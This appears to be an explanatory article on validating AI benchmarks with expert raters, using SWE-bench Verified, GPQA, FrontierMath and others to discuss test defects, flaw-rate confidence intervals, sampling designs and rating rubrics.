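# Using expert agreement to validate an AI benchmark: sampling, rating scales, strict raters, and what agreement shows

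## Why benchmark items are checked by experts

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it passes. Researchers use these scores to compare models, and companies quote them when they release a model. Some companies also use them to judge how dangerous a model might be. The scores are useful only if the tasks are fair and the marking is right, and in specialist subjects it takes a specialist to judge this. Benchmark builders therefore often have several experts rate each task before release, drop the tasks they find defective, and report how far the experts agreed. OpenAI used this kind of procedure to create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it published in August 2024. Three software developers rated each candidate task.

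### The parts of an item

Each task in a benchmark is called an item. It has a prompt, which the model receives; a reference solution, which the builders accept as correct; and a grader, which determines whether the model's answer passes. In a multiple-choice exam, the grader is an answer key. For code, it is usually a set of tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code and check the results.

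*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, takes its items from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss its faults. Each item starts from an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The prompt is the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the change. The reference solution is the human developer's patch. The grader consists of two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's patch, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. The other tests pass both before and after the developer's patch, so they check that nothing else broke. The model's patch has to pass all the tests, which the model doesn't see.

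Jimenez and colleagues used mechanical filters to select 2,294 benchmark items from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. The project had to have accepted the change, the change had to resolve an issue and touch the test files, at least one test had to go from failing to passing, and the code had to install and run. None of these filters checks whether the tests match what the issue describes. Running the reference solution doesn't check this either, because items were selected so that it passes.

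This matters because a developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular patch, usually after a discussion with colleagues, but the benchmark uses them to judge patches the developer never imagined. Jimenez and colleagues consider it a strength of their design that a model is free to solve an issue in its own way. In about 60% of the items, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the issue has been fixed.

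### How defects distort a score

A narrow test rejects correct solutions because it requires one particular implementation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of pylint-4551, in which a model must make a diagram-drawing tool use Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer chose that doesn't appear in the issue. A model that implements the same feature under another name fails with an import error before any test checks the diagrams.

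A wide test checks for behaviour that the prompt doesn't specify. In sympy-18199, the original pull request fixed three separate faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The prompt describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described fault and fail on the other two.

The example in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), scikit-learn-14520, has both defects. Its entire prompt is a question from a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The user noticed that one of the library's text-processing tools accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it, because the code inside fixes the value at `False`. The user points to the two relevant lines and asks whether they have missed something. A reasonable engineer could treat this as a bug and make the argument work, or decide that the argument is a leftover and remove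 it. The library's maintainers chose to remove it. The release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 0.22* list change 14520 as the deprecation of an unused parameter, with removal to follow in version 0.24.

The test reflects that decision. It calls the tool with `copy=True` and passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with specific wording, including both version numbers. An engineer who made the argument work would fail, as would one who guessed that the maintainers wanted a deprecation but phrased the warning differently. The test was a sound check on the maintainers' own patch, but the wording came from a discussion on the pull request, which the model cannot see. OpenAI judged the item nearly impossible to solve as it stood.

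Narrow and wide tests make models look weaker than they are, as do vague prompts and software environments that fail to install. Low-coverage tests make models look stronger than they are, because incomplete or wrong solutions can pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, django-10973, a task to change how the Django web framework passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches from AI agents that pass without the conversion.

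They count those 25 patches as wrong. Someone could object that the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention passwords that are numbers, which would make their stronger test look like a wide one. Deciding what a competent reader should have inferred from the prompt takes professional judgement and cannot be settled by running code. This is the main reason for having experts check the items.

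Defects in the set-up can inflate a score too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The grader counted an empty reply as a success on these tasks, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

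Some arithmetic shows how the errors combine. Suppose that a model truly solves a share *p* of the items, and that the grader rejects a share *r* of its correct solutions and accepts a share *a* of its wrong ones. Then:

observed score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If a model answers 60% of items correctly (*p*), and the grader rejects 20% of correct answers (*r*) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (*a*), the observed score is 52%. If *a* rises to 30%, the observed score matches the true score of 60%, even though the grader is wrong on 24% of the items. A plausible total is therefore not evidence that the items are sound.

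The formula also explains why unfair tests can go unnoticed for a while. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the items. At that level, a grader that rejects a fifth of all correct solutions lowers the model's score by about half a percentage point. If a model truly solves 80% of the items, the same grader lowers its score by 16 points, and even a perfect model scores at most 80% unless it has some other way of knowing what the hidden tests check.

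### The 2024 screening of SWE-bench

OpenAI had a particular reason to care about errors that understate a model's ability. It used SWE-bench scores in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking whether its models are approaching catastrophic levels of risk. Unaided software engineering was a key component of the "Medium" level in the framework's model autonomy category. If a benchmark makes a model look weaker than it is, the company may place it below a threshold the model has already crossed. In early August 2024, the best agents scored 20% on SWE-bench, and OpenAI's own testing had found items that looked hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill.

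To remove such items, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team worked with 93 developers experienced in Python and randomly sampled 1,699 of the 2,294 items. For each sampled item, three developers separately used a written rubric to rate whether the prompt was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI then applied an any-flag rule, removing every item in which at least one rater found a serious defect.

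Raters flagged 38.3% of the items for unclear prompts and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the items for these or other major defects, which left about 540. It kept 500 of those, including as many as it could that would need more than an hour's work and choosing the rest at random.

Many items had both kinds of flag. The two shares, 38.3% and 61.1%, add up to 99.4%, but the rule removed only 68.3% of the items in all, so at least 31.1% must have had both. That means at least four in five of the items flagged for an unclear prompt were also flagged for unfair tests. This overlap is to be expected, because when a prompt allows several readings, a test that fits one of them will reject solutions that fit the others.

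With the best of the open-source scaffolds (the software that lets a model search files and edit code), GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the items in the new set, against 16% on the original. Some of that rise could have come from an easier mix of items, since raters estimated that over a fifth of the original items would take a developer more than an hour, compared with under a tenth of the new ones. OpenAI also compared scores within bands of estimated difficulty, and they still rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which hold the most items. This is decent evidence that the screening removed unfair items, though some of the flagged items may have been harder in ways that the time estimates missed.

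An item could be flagged and still be solvable. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the items that were kept, which made up 31.7% of the original set. If it had failed every removed item, it would have scored about 10.5% on the original set. It actually scored 16%, which implies that it passed roughly 8% of the removed items. This estimate is rough, and some of those passes may be wrong patches that weak tests failed to catch, but it is consistent with OpenAI's remark that the filter was probably overzealous. OpenAI accepted losing some good items so that it could be more confident in the ones it kept.

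The screening was also one-sided, because both standing questions were about why a good solution might fail. Raters who noticed that a bad solution might pass could report it only in a free-text field for other problems. As a result, low-coverage tests remained in the benchmark. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, and Yu and colleagues, using much more aggressive tests, rejected almost a fifth of the passing patches from the 30 leading agents. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after finding flawed tests among the approved items and signs that models had trained on the solutions.

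### Agreement, soundness and validity

The agreement figure reported for a benchmark shows only how far its expert raters agree with each other. Readers tend to assume it also shows that the items are sound and that the score measures the ability the benchmark is named for.

Testing theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement stays the same when some condition changes. The condition always needs to be stated, because ratings may be consistent across raters while a model's score varies widely between runs or between selections of items. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular purpose. The 2014 edition of the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a reference work for test makers, applies validity to the interpretation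 of scores and treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake.

The same work uses a wrong answer key as an example of an error that damages validity without affecting reliability. The grader of scikit-learn-14520 behaves like a wrong answer key. It rejects a working `copy` argument on every run, so repeating the evaluation will never expose the fault.

Agreement between raters is a form of reliability. Artstein and Poesio (2008) write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if different people label items consistently, they have probably understood the instructions in a similar way. If they do not, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. Agreement is therefore necessary for trusting the labels, but it does not guarantee that they are correct, because two raters may share a prejudice and both be mistaken.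 Caban (2026) makes the same point in *Measurement Without Validity* about evaluations in which a language model plays a human customer. If the simulated customer behaves unlike a real one, judges can agree perfectly about the conversations and still be measuring the wrong thing.

Experts can agree completely on a benchmark that contains flawed items. In an invented example, ten of 100 items have low-coverage tests, and three experts judge only whether each item's tests would reject a valid solution. All three correctly answer "no" for every item. Their agreement is 100%, but the flaw rate, the share of items too defective to measure what they should, is 10%. Experts may also disagree about a usable item, as when three careful developers split over a terse bug report that most of their colleagues would find clear enough.

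Zhu and colleagues split soundness into two conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should report success if and only if the agent has completed the task. The airline tasks in τ-bench fail the first condition because an agent that knows nothing about ticketing rules can pass them. The password test in django-10973 fails the second, if Yu and colleagues are right about it.

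A benchmark can support a false claim even if all its items are sound. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain that runs from a phenomenon, through a task and a metric, to a claim. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. An expert who checks individual items is checking the task and the metric. This doesn't establish whether grade-school problems are a good stand-in for mathematical reasoning, or whether a model has seen the answers before. OpenAI warned of both kinds of limit in 2024, when it said that models had probably seen SWE-bench's public code in training and that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of what the "Medium" autonomy level was about. A SWE-bench score might therefore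 be good evidence of how well a model fixes bugs in popular Python libraries but poor evidence of its autonomy in general. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that the benchmark measured its target.

Some papers don't report an agreement figure at all. Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 gave no statistic for agreement beyond chance. He picked the papers to illustrate different failings, so the proportion may not hold for the field. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gives the share of items flagged but no agreement coefficient. OpenAI did release the developers' ratings, so readers can calculate one.

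## Drawing the sample and choosing how many experts rate each item

Expert time is expensive, so benchmark builders have to decide how many items to check and how many experts should rate each one. Both numbers depend on whether the builders want to estimate the flaw rate, remove every bad item, or find out how much experts agree.

A random sample is enough to estimate a benchmark's flaw rate and, if at least two experts rate each item, how much they agree. It isn't enough to clean the benchmark, because it shows roughly how many of the unrated items are flawed but not which ones. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2024 by drawing SWE-bench Verified only from the SWE-bench items its developers had rated, which excluded the other 595.

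Removing every item that any expert flags can clean a benchmark well but overestimate its flaw rate. Suppose 10% of the items are flawed, and each expert flags 80% of the flawed items and mistakenly flags 10% of the sound ones. If three such experts rate every item independently, 99% of the flawed items will get at least one flag, but so will 27% of the sound ones. The rule would then remove 34% of the benchmark, more than three times the true flaw rate. False alarms like these could explain why OpenAI thought its own filter of this type probably removed too many items.

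### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. The flaw rate in the sample is then a fair estimate of the flaw rate in the whole benchmark, and standard formulas give its margin of error. But a small group of items, such as the hardest ones, may barely appear in the sample.

A stratified sample fixes this. The builders divide the items into groups, draw at random within each group, and weight each group's result by its share of the benchmark. For example, a benchmark might have 800 short tasks and 200 long ones. Experts rate 50 of each and find 2 flawed short tasks (4%) and 15 flawed long ones (30%). Pooling the 100 ratings gives 17%, which is too high because long tasks make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the benchmark. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%. Stratifying helps most when the groups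 have very different flaw rates.

A targeted sample consists of items that already look suspicious, often because strong models keep failing them. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified used one. Targeting finds many flaws per hour of expert time, but the resulting flaw rate doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. If models keep failing 150 items in a benchmark of 1,000, and experts find 90 of those 150 flawed, the flaw rate in the sample is 60%. That rate can't be extended to all 1,000 items, because the 150 were chosen for looking suspicious. The experts have shown only that at least 90 items, or 9% of the benchmark, are flawed.

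The experts need to rate a random sample of the other 850 items to get from the minimum to an estimate. If they rate 100 and find 4 flawed, the best estimate is 34 flawed items among the 850 and 124 in total, or about 12% of the benchmark. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the total is between about 10% and 17%.

The minimum also mainly covers one kind of flaw. Items that models keep failing are a good place to look for narrow and wide tests, but low-coverage tests will mostly be found in items that models seem to solve.

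### The margin of error of a flaw rate

If experts find *x* flawed items in a random sample of *n*, the estimated flaw rate is *p* = *x*/*n*. The simplest 95% interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small rates, and when *x* is zero it has no width at all. Wilson's interval is a better choice:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

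If 8 items in a sample of 100 are flawed, the 95% confidence interval for the benchmark's flaw rate runs from about 4% to 15%. If a builder reports "an 8% flaw rate" from this sample, the true rate could be half that or nearly double.

A benchmark can contain flawed items even if experts find none in a random sample of 100. If 3% of a large benchmark's items were flawed, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The 95% upper limit on the flaw rate is therefore about 3%. For a sample of *n* items with no flaws, the upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

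These formulas apply when the sample is a small part of the benchmark. When it is a large part, fewer items are left unrated, so the margin of error is smaller. It is multiplied by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the size of the benchmark and *n* is the size of the sample. For 100 items out of 500, this factor is 0.90, which makes little difference. For the 1,699 items that OpenAI's developers rated out of SWE-bench's 2,294, it is 0.51, which reduces the margin on the 61.1% flagged for unfair tests from 2.3 percentage points to 1.2. If a sample of 100 items from a benchmark of 150 contains no flawed items, the other 50 probably contain no more than about two.

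The correction is right only for claims about the benchmark's own items. It doesn't apply to estimates of how often the same construction method would produce flawed items, because the whole benchmark is itself a sample of the items that method could produce.

That broader question raises another difficulty, which is that items often come from few sources. All of SWE-bench comes from 12 repositories (software projects with their code and history). Items from one repository share maintainers, testing habits and a style of bug report, so a flaw in one makes a flaw in another more likely. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

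effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*)

Here *m* is the number of items from each source and *c* is the correlation between flaws in items from the same source. With 10 items from each of 12 repositories and a correlation of 0.1, the 120 items carry as much information as 63 independent ones. With 100 items from each, the 1,200 items carry only as much as 110 independent ones. Adding more items from the same 12 repositories can never raise this figure above 120.

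This penalty applies to conclusions about Python projects in general, and also when the builders rate items from only a few chosen repositories. It doesn't apply when a simple random sample of SWE-bench is used to estimate the flaw rate of SWE-bench itself, because its 12 repositories are the whole population.

Repeated outputs from one task cause the same problem. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of training models to judge whether evidence is sufficient, raters judged 40 outputs from each model version, but these were repeated answers to only eight task templates. The paper acknowledges that these are not 40 independent tasks and that its Wilson intervals ignore the clustering.

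Confidence intervals don't account for mistakes by the experts themselves, which can matter more than sampling error. The creators of TACRED, a dataset for training programs to classify relations in text, inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Another team later put the rate at around 50%, using a smaller and biased sample. A third team then inspected every item and found 23.9%. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) presents this history as a lesson in using large enough samples, but sample size probably wasn't the main problem with the first estimate. Twenty errors in 300 items gives an interval of roughly 4% to 10%, well below 23.9%. More likely, the creators missed errors, used a narrower definition of an error, or drew an unrepresentative sample. Inspecting more items in the same way would not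 have fixed any of these problems.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has a similar history. At release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. When it wrote *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. In June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. An early second review covered only 35 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru. Even with a sample that small, a 7% rate would have an upper limit of about 20%, well below 42%. The later count may include milder errors than the first estimate did, since Epoch could repair most of the problems. Still, the 2% figure shows that the number of known errors can be a poor guide to how many remain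 undiscovered.

### Dividing 300 ratings between items and raters

With a budget of 300 ratings, builders could have 300 items rated once, 100 items rated three times, or 60 items rated five times. In the table, 10% of items are truly flawed, and the same invented experts as before catch 80% of flawed items and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. An item counts as flawed if most of its raters flag it.

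| Design | Flawed items in the sample, on average | Share judged flawed, on average | Sampling margin (95%) | Pairs of ratings on the same item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 items, 1 rating each | 30 | 17.0% | ±4.3 points | 0 |
| 100 items, 3 ratings each | 10 | 11.5% | ±6.3 points | 300 |
| 60 items, 5 ratings each | 6 | 10.2% | ±7.7 points | 600 |

Single ratings give the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is biased. Nine in ten items are sound, so even a modest rate of false alarms adds nine points to the estimate. With bias and sampling error combined, the typical error is about 7 points for single ratings, 3.5 points for three ratings per item and 4 points for five, so three raters per item is the best choice here.

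This changes if the builders know how often their experts make mistakes, because they can then correct the estimate: (17% − 10%)/(80% − 10%) = 10%. After this kind of correction, the three designs have margins of about 6, 7 and 8 points, so rating more items once is best. But the builders have to learn those error rates from items they already know to be sound or flawed, or from items that several experts rate. A mixed design can therefore make sense, such as one rating on each of 180 items and three on each of another 40, for the same total of 300 ratings.

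All of this assumes that experts make mistakes independently. If they tend to overlook the same flaws, the third and fifth ratings add much less than they do in the table. Such shared mistakes could partly explain the TACRED and FrontierMath cases.

Most research on this trade-off is about a different task, finding out which of two models is better. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that for comparing two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into two categories) on a large enough budget, it is best to collect one label per item (a human's judgement of the right answer) and spend the rest on more items. In their simplified argument, random label errors shrink the expected gap between the classifiers' scores but don't reverse it. A majority vote among three labellers widens the gap by a factor of at most 1.5. Tripling the number of items helps more, as much as widening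 the gap by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings for smaller budgets, and single labels were best in all of them.

The result doesn't directly apply to flaw rates. When two classifiers are compared, label noise affects both, and the better one still scores higher on average. A flaw rate is an absolute number, so false alarms raise it directly, as the 17% in the table shows. Dorner and Hardt also note that their theorem can fail when unlabelled items are costly, as coding items are, since each needs a working software environment. A benchmark with 100 items also doesn't have 300 for its experts to rate once each.

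*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested how often a repeated human evaluation would rank systems in the same order. Rankings were consistently more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated twice.

Two other papers, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) and *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that the best split between items and ratings per item depends on how models are scored. *Forest vs Tree* simulated comparisons between two models, using patterns of disagreement from five real datasets on subjects such as toxic comments and job-related tweets. When the score was accuracy against the majority vote, one or very few ratings per item usually worked best. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, the better model came out ahead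 86% of the time with one rating on each of 2,500 items, but only 56% with 25 ratings on each of 100. When the score measured how well a model matched the full spread of human opinion, the best designs usually had more than ten ratings per item.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from *Forest vs Tree* that the usual one to five raters are often too few to capture real differences of opinion. The number needed may be even higher, because the *Forest vs Tree* simulation treats ratings as independent and ignores that the same person brings the same habits to every item. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included those habits, the best number of raters for one dataset of chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100. Both results come from simulations on subjective tasks, and Pandita and colleagues say they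 have not validated theirs with newly collected ratings.

When checking benchmark items, it helps to separate questions of fact from questions of opinion. Whether a test requires a function name that the prompt never mentions is a question of fact, and a few careful experts should get it right. Whether a terse bug report is clear enough is partly a matter of opinion, so the builders would want to know what share of competent developers would find it unclear. Three ratings give only a very rough estimate of that share. If 30% of developers would call a prompt unclear, all three raters will accept it 34% of the time, and at least two will reject it 22% of the time.

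Estimating agreement requires a different balance between the number of items and the number of raters. Items rated only once can't be used to estimate it. More raters per item produce more pairs of ratings to compare, but a small set of items may contain very few flaws to disagree about. *Grading reflective essays*, a study of a marking tool, gives the sample sizes needed to distinguish moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.40) from high agreement (0.75), where kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The study would need 28 items if the feature being rated appeared in half of them, but 77 if it appeared in a tenth. It also reports that using more than three raters adds little statistical power.

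*Gothenburg direct observation tool for assessing person-centred care (GDOT-PCC)* instead used many raters and few video-recorded consultations because that was easier to arrange. The recordings contained too few examples of staff documenting care for the study to assess agreement on that behaviour. The design with 60 items and five raters would have the same problem with any flaw that affects only 2% or 3% of items.

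Adding raters can greatly reduce the number of items a study needs. In one example from *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*, which deals with numerical ratings, a study with five raters needs 42 to 69 subjects (the items being rated), depending on the statistical method. With ten raters it needs only 10 to 12, and so fewer ratings in total. Extra raters help because the coefficient counts systematic differences between raters as disagreement, and a handful of raters gives little information about how much raters in general differ, however many items they rate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, likewise warns that adding items does nothing if the problem is rater disagreement. Builders who plan to use numerical ratings can also start from the precision they want. *Confidence Intervals and Sample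 Size for the ICC in Two-Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) provides a free tool that finds the number of raters or subjects needed for a confidence interval of a given width.

### How dataset builders choose sample sizes in practice

Few builders seem to do calculations like these. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets at leading language-processing conferences. Of these, 314 reported some human annotation or validation. They recorded how each team had managed quality, including whether it estimated an error rate, how many items it inspected, and how it reported agreement. One experienced researcher did all the coding, in several passes that took over 100 hours, so the survey has no agreement figure, a weakness Klie and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect the survey to make quality management look better than it generally is, because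 the papers came from selective conferences and described popular datasets.

Only 18% of the papers with human annotation reported an error rate. Of the 80 rates the survey found, 64 came from inspecting part of the dataset. The median sample was 200 items. No paper gave a reason for its sample size, and many teams had picked a round number such as 100 or 200.

To judge whether the samples were large enough, Klie and colleagues calculated an exact 95% interval for each error rate and measured its half-width, the largest distance from the estimate to either end. Almost all the intervals were very wide. The median error rate was 6%. If a team finds that rate in a sample of 200 items, with 12 errors, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. They base this on a true error rate of 5%, for which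 456 items give a margin of about 2 percentage points. They call this calculation optimistic because it assumes that the items are independent. A team following the recommendation would rate every item in a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified.

Agreement figures were more common, appearing in 52% of the papers with human annotators. Of 288 agreement values, 91 came from a subset of the data, again with a median of 200 items. Klie and colleagues suggest about 500 items here too, for an expected agreement of 0.8 and a margin of 0.05. They found no paper that gave a confidence interval for its agreement value. In 52% of cases, the paper didn't interpret the value, and in another 27% it offered only a loose description such as "high" or "fair". Some papers called values below 0.3 "reasonable".

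## Writing the questions and the rating scale

Benchmark builders can show an expert an item with its reference answer and ask whether the item is fair. Or they can ask the expert to solve the item without seeing the reference answer, and then compare the expert's answer with it. These methods catch different flaws, so agreement among experts means something different in each case.

### Rating an item or solving it

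If experts solve an item and arrive at the reference answer, that answer is probably right and the prompt probably contains what a solver needs. David Rein and colleagues relied on this in 2023 when they built GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Their paper, *GPQA*, reports that experts got 65% of the questions right. They also made a smaller "Diamond" set, which keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

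An expert can disagree with a correct reference answer by slipping, knowing too little about a neighbouring specialism, or misreading a vague question, so the 65% doesn't mean that a third of the reference answers were wrong. Rein and colleagues put expert accuracy at 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. For the other 26%, someone has to work out whether the fault lies with the answer, the question or the expert. The Diamond rule skips that work by dropping the question, which also removes sound questions that one expert happened to miss. The rule is good at removing wrong reference answers, because two experts guessing at random among four options would both pick a wrong reference answer only one time in 16. Most of the wrong answers that survive will therefore be ones where the experts share the question writer's mistake.

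Having a person solve the questions also tests the grader. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) shows this with IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. One specialist wrote all the questions and reference answers. A second person then answered 180 of them, using only the question and a passage of regulatory text. Pall marked these answers with the same text-matching procedure used for the models' answers, and 86.1% matched the reference.

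That left 25 mismatches, eight of them on questions that required a calculation. Pall checked those eight by hand and found that the two people had reached the same result every time but differed in things like currency symbols, units, date formats and how much working they showed. So the grader had rejected eight correct answers out of 44, and an expert who read only the questions and reference answers would have had little reason to suspect it. The same procedure also marked 99 of one DeepSeek model's answers wrong, but a second model acting as judge accepted 93 of them.

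Solving can also miss flaws in the grader. Each solver produces one answer, which doesn't show how the grader would treat other valid answers. It also doesn't show whether the grader would accept a wrong answer, unless the solver makes a mistake. A rater can consider answers that no solver has given.

The main weakness of rating is that a reference answer looks more convincing to someone who has just read it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The question applies a law of metal fatigue and requires a maximum number of loading cycles, which the prompt doesn't supply. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a solver who picked it would expose the gap at once. A rater who has read the solution may accept ten million without noticing that it was a choice.

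Quick reviews can miss wrong reference answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) told reviewers to spend about three to five minutes on each review. They had to consider whether the answer was plausible, but they didn't have to verify it if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* closely examined 99 of the benchmark's physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The 99 weren't a random sample, because the paper selected text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning, which are the kind a five-minute review can't check.

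Having experts solve the problems takes much longer. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), one expert in machine learning and one in finance solved a sample of problems, compared their answers with the reference answers and then checked the reasoning behind them. This took about 24 minutes per problem.

The reviewers for *FrontierScience* (2026) read each question with its answer and a full explanation, and the builders discarded the question if the writer and reviewer couldn't agree. Reviewers can check an explanation line by line, but reading it can also make them more likely to accept the writer's reasoning. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine a model's responses alongside the question and its reference solution. That seems a good compromise for questions with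 a definite answer, because a different answer from the model can expose a hidden assumption without the expert having to solve the question from scratch.

For SWE-bench, OpenAI chose to have engineers rate the items with the developer's patch and the tests in full view. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), which later built an automated tool around the same rubric, estimates that the ratings still took 2,265 hours of engineers' time, or about 27 minutes each. For the simplest items, writing a fix might have taken less time. But if a rater's fix had failed the tests, someone would still have had to judge whether the fix was wrong or the test was too narrow.

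### The SWE-bench Verified rubric

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* split the rating of each item into three parts. In the first, the rater reads the issue text and imagines being an experienced engineer who has the whole codebase but can't ask anyone for clarification. The rater may not follow external links or read the discussion below the issue, because the model will see neither. In the second, the rater studies the developer's patch and the tests, and judges whether every reasonable solution would pass. OpenAI told raters to look especially for function names, variable names and error messages that the tests rely on but the issue doesn't mention.

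Each of these two parts has a scale from 0 to 3, with an example item for every level:

| Level | Is the issue text clear enough? | Example | Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Well-specified"; the requirements are clear | pylint-5201 | The tests "perfectly cover all possible solutions" | sympy-13574 |
| 1 | "Some blanks to fill in", but a sensible interpretation exists | sympy-18030 | Most correct solutions pass, but "some unusual solutions may be missed" | scikit-learn-12471 |
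| 2 | "Vague", with "room for ambiguity"; unclear what success would look like | scikit-learn-14520 | The tests work, but may miss "some perfectly reasonable solutions" | sympy-17022 |
| 3 | "Almost impossible to understand" without more information | pylint-5743 | The tests are "too narrow/broad", or look for something other than the issue | scikit-learn-14520 |

OpenAI treated ratings of 0 and 1 as minor and 2 and 3 as severe. It removed an item if even one rater gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

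OpenAI's 2024 announcement shows an item rated 0 on both scales. In it, a user of the mathematics library sympy reports that the function `kernS` crashes on (2\*x)/(x-1) and gives the code that triggers the crash. The test runs the same expression and checks that the result is right. The example of a poor item is scikit-learn-14520, the one about the ignored `copy` argument, which is rated 2 for its prompt and 3 for its tests. Separate questions are useful here because the two faults need different repairs. If the builders had rewritten the prompt to ask for a deprecation warning, the test would still have failed anyone who worded the warning differently.

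OpenAI asked raters to open the pull request and familiarise themselves with it before they judged the prompt. This order is a weakness because the pull request contains the solution, and a vague issue is easier to understand once you know the solution. Raters could have judged the prompt first and opened the pull request afterwards, with no extra work.

Raters had to write a reason of at least 100 characters for both ratings, and for the prompt rating OpenAI also asked them to cite specific files, functions or lines of code where relevant. A hundred characters is about one sentence, so the rule can't force anyone to think hard, but it does leave a record that other people can check. If a rater gives the tests a 2 and names the function that the issue never mentions, a colleague can confirm that in a minute instead of redoing the review, as they would have to with only the score.

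The third part covers the item as a whole. The rater estimates how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the codebase would need to fix the issue: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. If the issue is too vague to solve, the rater assumes that someone has clarified the goal. OpenAI used these estimates to describe the benchmark and choose its final mix of items, but not to decide whether an item was sound.

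The time estimates are probably too low. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 39% of the approved items have an estimate of under 15 minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four of these, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four items are far too few to correct the scale, and Brand and Denain note that nobody specified how well the engineers knew the code. But the raters had just read the finished patch when they made their estimates, and a five-line fix looks quick to someone who hasn't had to work out which lines to change. The estimates still seem to order the items sensibly. The average patch changes 5 lines in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band.

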